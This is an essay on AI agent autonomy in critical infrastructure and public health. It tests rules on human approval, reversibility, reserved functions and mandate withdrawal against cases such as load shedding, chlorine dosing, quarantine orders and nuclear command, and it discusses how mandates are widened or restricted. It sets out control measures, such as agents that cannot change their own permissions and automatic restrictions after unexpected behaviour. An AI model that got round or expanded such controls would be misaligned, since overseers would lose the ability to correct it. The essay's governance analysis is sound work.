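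| Ban on full autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* |
| Functions reserved for people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the list | No |
| Reversibility, applied strictly | No* | Yes | No* | No* | No |
| Power to change goals and withdraw the mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* |

### Where the lines go wrong

Cutting off a million customers is consequential, so a rule that requires a human decision first would forbid automatic load shedding. Its supporters could reply that people made the decision when they set the relay. But by that reasoning, any AI agent with a written mandate would also comply, and the rule would no longer require anyone to decide at the time.

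The maximum-level method has a different problem with relays. A relay can't reason or plan, so it would get the lowest capability rating and be limited to A1, the level at which it may act only when a person calls on it. Zheng and colleagues designed the scale for AI agents, and they write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope. But their table of capability levels doesn't include that exception, so if it were applied literally, it would restrict a relay for being simple, even though that simplicity makes it easy to test.

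A strict reversibility rule forbids load shedding because a power cut can kill someone on a home ventilator. But the rule doesn't account for the harm from not acting. If the relay doesn't cut power, the whole grid may black out. Chlorine dosing raises the same problem. The operator can't recall over-chlorinated water that residents have already drunk, and Zheng and colleagues give control commands for an industrial chemical process as an example of irreversible actions. But too little chlorine can cause infections, which are also irreversible.

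A looser rule would treat an action as reversible if people can end it. It would allow load shedding, because the utility can reconnect its customers, and the quarantine order, because a court can lift it, even though the person can't get back a week spent confined at home. The strict and loose versions of the reversibility rule therefore each get one of these two cases wrong.

For chlorine dosing, a rule about consequential actions has to define "consequential". If small changes count, the operator will get more approval requests than she can read, and if they don't, they can add up without anyone's approval. The maximum-level method handles this case better because A3 accepts safeguards in place of approval, and the pump's limits are a safeguard. Those limits also partly address CISA's concern about language models, since they prevent the most dangerous doses and the agent can choose only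 from the doses they allow. The ban on full autonomy also allows the dosing, but it would do so even if the pump had no limits.

A boil-water notice is consequential and irreversible, so two of the lines would hold it back until a person approves it. That is sensible when someone is available to approve it. But if there were bacteria in the pipes at 3:10 in the morning and the health officer's phone was switched off, the approval requirement would leave 30,000 people without a warning. The utility could solve this by giving the notice agent A4 for that one task, but Zheng and colleagues' method leaves it to the organisation to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

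That discretion also means the method could allow the quarantine order. A health department that considered the risk acceptable could authorise it at A4 or A5, and the person confined would have no say. The ban on full autonomy allows the order because an agent can issue it with an ordinary tool for sending documents, without writing code. Mitchell and colleagues would probably object, since they consider human judgement essential for high-stakes decisions, but their definition depends only on what an agent can program, regardless of what it can do to someone. The definition has also become harder to apply. Coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run new code, so the ban's scope now depends almost entirely on what counts as a predefined constraint.

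Drawing the line at the power to withdraw the mandate also fails in the quarantine case. A parliament might repeal the law next month, but that won't help someone who has to stay at home tonight. This line concerns whether people still govern the arrangement as a whole, and an arrangement can meet it even when a single decision wrongs somebody.

Only the line that reserves a list of functions for people holds up on the hard cases without qualification. This is partly because people can list whatever they already believe belongs there, so the line records their judgement without explaining it. For quarantine, though, there is a good reason to reserve the decision. Someone the state confines should be able to put their case to a person who can change the decision and has to answer for it. The same reason would reserve decisions about involuntary treatment and evictions for people, but not decisions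 about chlorine doses.

Of the other lines, the power to withdraw the mandate and the ban on full autonomy have one asterisk each. But the ban scores well mainly because it allows everything in the table. Requiring the power to withdraw would forbid some arrangements that look harmless day to day, such as a waterworks that nobody can run by hand any more.

### What a reserved function includes

Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether a reserved function can survive in practice, because nearly everyone agrees on the principle. On 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against,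 and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. These states have not accepted a common rule for the whole system that leads to a launch, though a vote against the resolution doesn't mean that a government wants machines to launch missiles.

The agreements governments do make are vague. In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in the words of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A person can be involved without deciding anything, and someone has to determine which operations are major. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*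 (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control".

A health department could run into the same difficulty. Suppose the law allows only a health officer to order a quarantine, but an AI system selects the people, summarises the evidence and drafts each order. Her signature would satisfy a rule that covers only the final decision. A rule modelled on "informing and executing" would also require people to control how the evidence reaches her, for example by having someone else check the laboratory result. The broader rule protects people better but takes more staff time, and an agency under pressure will be tempted to interpret it narrowly.

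### The case for letting AI systems act

Any rule that makes an AI system wait for a person causes delay, which can be deadly. A grid's frequency can collapse before an operator has read the alarm. An insulin pump that woke its wearer to approve every dose would be nearly useless at night. In both cases, people have concluded that letting a machine act within tested limits is safer than waiting for a person who would respond too late.

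People also make mistakes, and sometimes hide them. In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure got into the drinking water of Walkerton, Ontario. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. A public inquiry found that for years the operators had used too little chlorine and entered false readings in their records. The utility's manager also concealed bad laboratory results, which delayed the boil-water notice. An agent that sent the notice as soon as those results arrived would have spared some residents. Mitchell and colleagues concede that AI agents may be more consistent than people because they don't get hungry, tired or moody.

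Walkerton is clearer evidence for automation than for AI agents. The inquiry concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at the contaminated well would have prevented the outbreak. Such monitors can sound an alarm or shut off a well by a fixed rule. Before a utility gives an agent discretion to save time, it should check whether a simpler device would save just as much. CISA's guidance similarly recommends considering established technology first.

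People have also prevented disasters that machines might have caused. In 1980, US warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. Because they had separate evidence, the case is weak support for relying on a reviewer who sees only what the AI system shows her.

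### Rare failures and good records

The trade-off between speed and rare disasters can depend on a number nobody knows. Suppose AI agents that act without approval save two lives a year in a region because they respond faster. Each year, they also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that kills 1,000 people. On average, the net result is

2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 life saved a year

If the chance of the failure is actually 1 in 200, the result becomes

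2 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −3

or three lives lost a year. A few good years can't tell the region which of these systems it has. The safer one has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through five years without the disaster, and the more dangerous one has a 97.5 per cent chance.

The agents break even if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 500. A system with exactly that risk would still have a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster for 1,500 years, so the region would need a clean record of about 1,500 years to be reasonably sure that its agents do better. Three hundred similar regions could collect that much experience in five years, but only if their failures were independent and nobody changed the agents during those years. If they all used the same model, one hidden fault could affect every region at once.

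Success nevertheless creates pressure to extend the mandate. After each quiet night, the expense of an operator looks harder to justify, while the disaster she might prevent remains unseen. In Utah's acne pilot, physicians stop approving each prescription in advance after the first 100 patients. If the AI system made a serious error with 1 patient in 200, it would have a 61 per cent chance of getting through those 100 patients without making one.

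### Who may move the line

CyberScoop reports that the Five Eyes guidance makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need human approval. ASD also recommends that agents be unable to change their own permissions. Zheng and colleagues leave the decision to the organisation using the agents, and say it should never allow more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for.

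That works for Google's cooling, where Google bears much of the harm from a mistake. In the town, the utility saves the operator's salary, but a mistake could harm the residents who drink the water. The utility should therefore be able to propose a wider mandate but not approve it alone. The health department or the drinking-water regulator should have to agree, after publishing the evidence so that residents can object. Tightening the mandate should be much easier. The night operator should be able to move the dosing agent from veto to approval mode by herself and explain why in the morning.

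A clean record isn't enough evidence for a wider mandate. The utility should test all the agents together on conditions rarer than any in its records, and give experienced operators the same simulated nights for comparison. It should also time the return to manual operation. CISA recommends comparing false alarms with how often the real problem occurs, which matters a great deal for boil-water notices. Suppose the water is contaminated on two nights a year, and the agents detect both but raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 363. They would send

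2 + 0.01 × 363 ≈ 5.6 notices a year

and nearly two-thirds of them would be wrong. An agent that is right on 99 per cent of clean nights could still teach residents to ignore it.

Before the utility gives the agents more autonomy, it should write down what would lead it to reduce that autonomy, because after a year of savings it will find reasons to excuse a bad result. Zheng and colleagues' method lets an organisation move a system from A3 back to A2 without rating its capability again. ASD goes further, recommending rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The town might have such a rule take effect after two unexplained dose changes in a month.

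### Should an emergency loosen the line?

An emergency leaves less time for human approval, which is an argument for letting AI systems do more. But their forecasts are also least reliable in emergencies, because storms and epidemics produce conditions that rarely appear in training data. Their mistakes may also do more harm then, because hospitals and repair crews are already busy.

The better approach is to decide in advance which actions are allowed in an emergency. Load shedding already works this way, since nobody gives the relays new powers during a crisis. The town could let the notice agent send a warning text the department has already approved if no health officer answers within ten minutes. The permission should cover only protective actions the utility has tested and should expire after a few hours unless a person renews it.

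For reserved functions, an emergency should make the rule stricter. In May 2026, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions "in all cases", with no exception for a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) considers such promises necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. It warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement, and that leaders under stress are prone to trust a machine over themselves. It proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. For quarantine, the equivalent would be software that can't issue an order without the officer's own key, however many cases are waiting. If the queue grows too long, the health department should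 call in more officers.

If the town's forecast agent could declare the emergency, a dirty probe might set off a false contamination alarm and also give the other agents the power to act on it. The declaration should therefore come from a person or from an instrument that none of the agents can influence.
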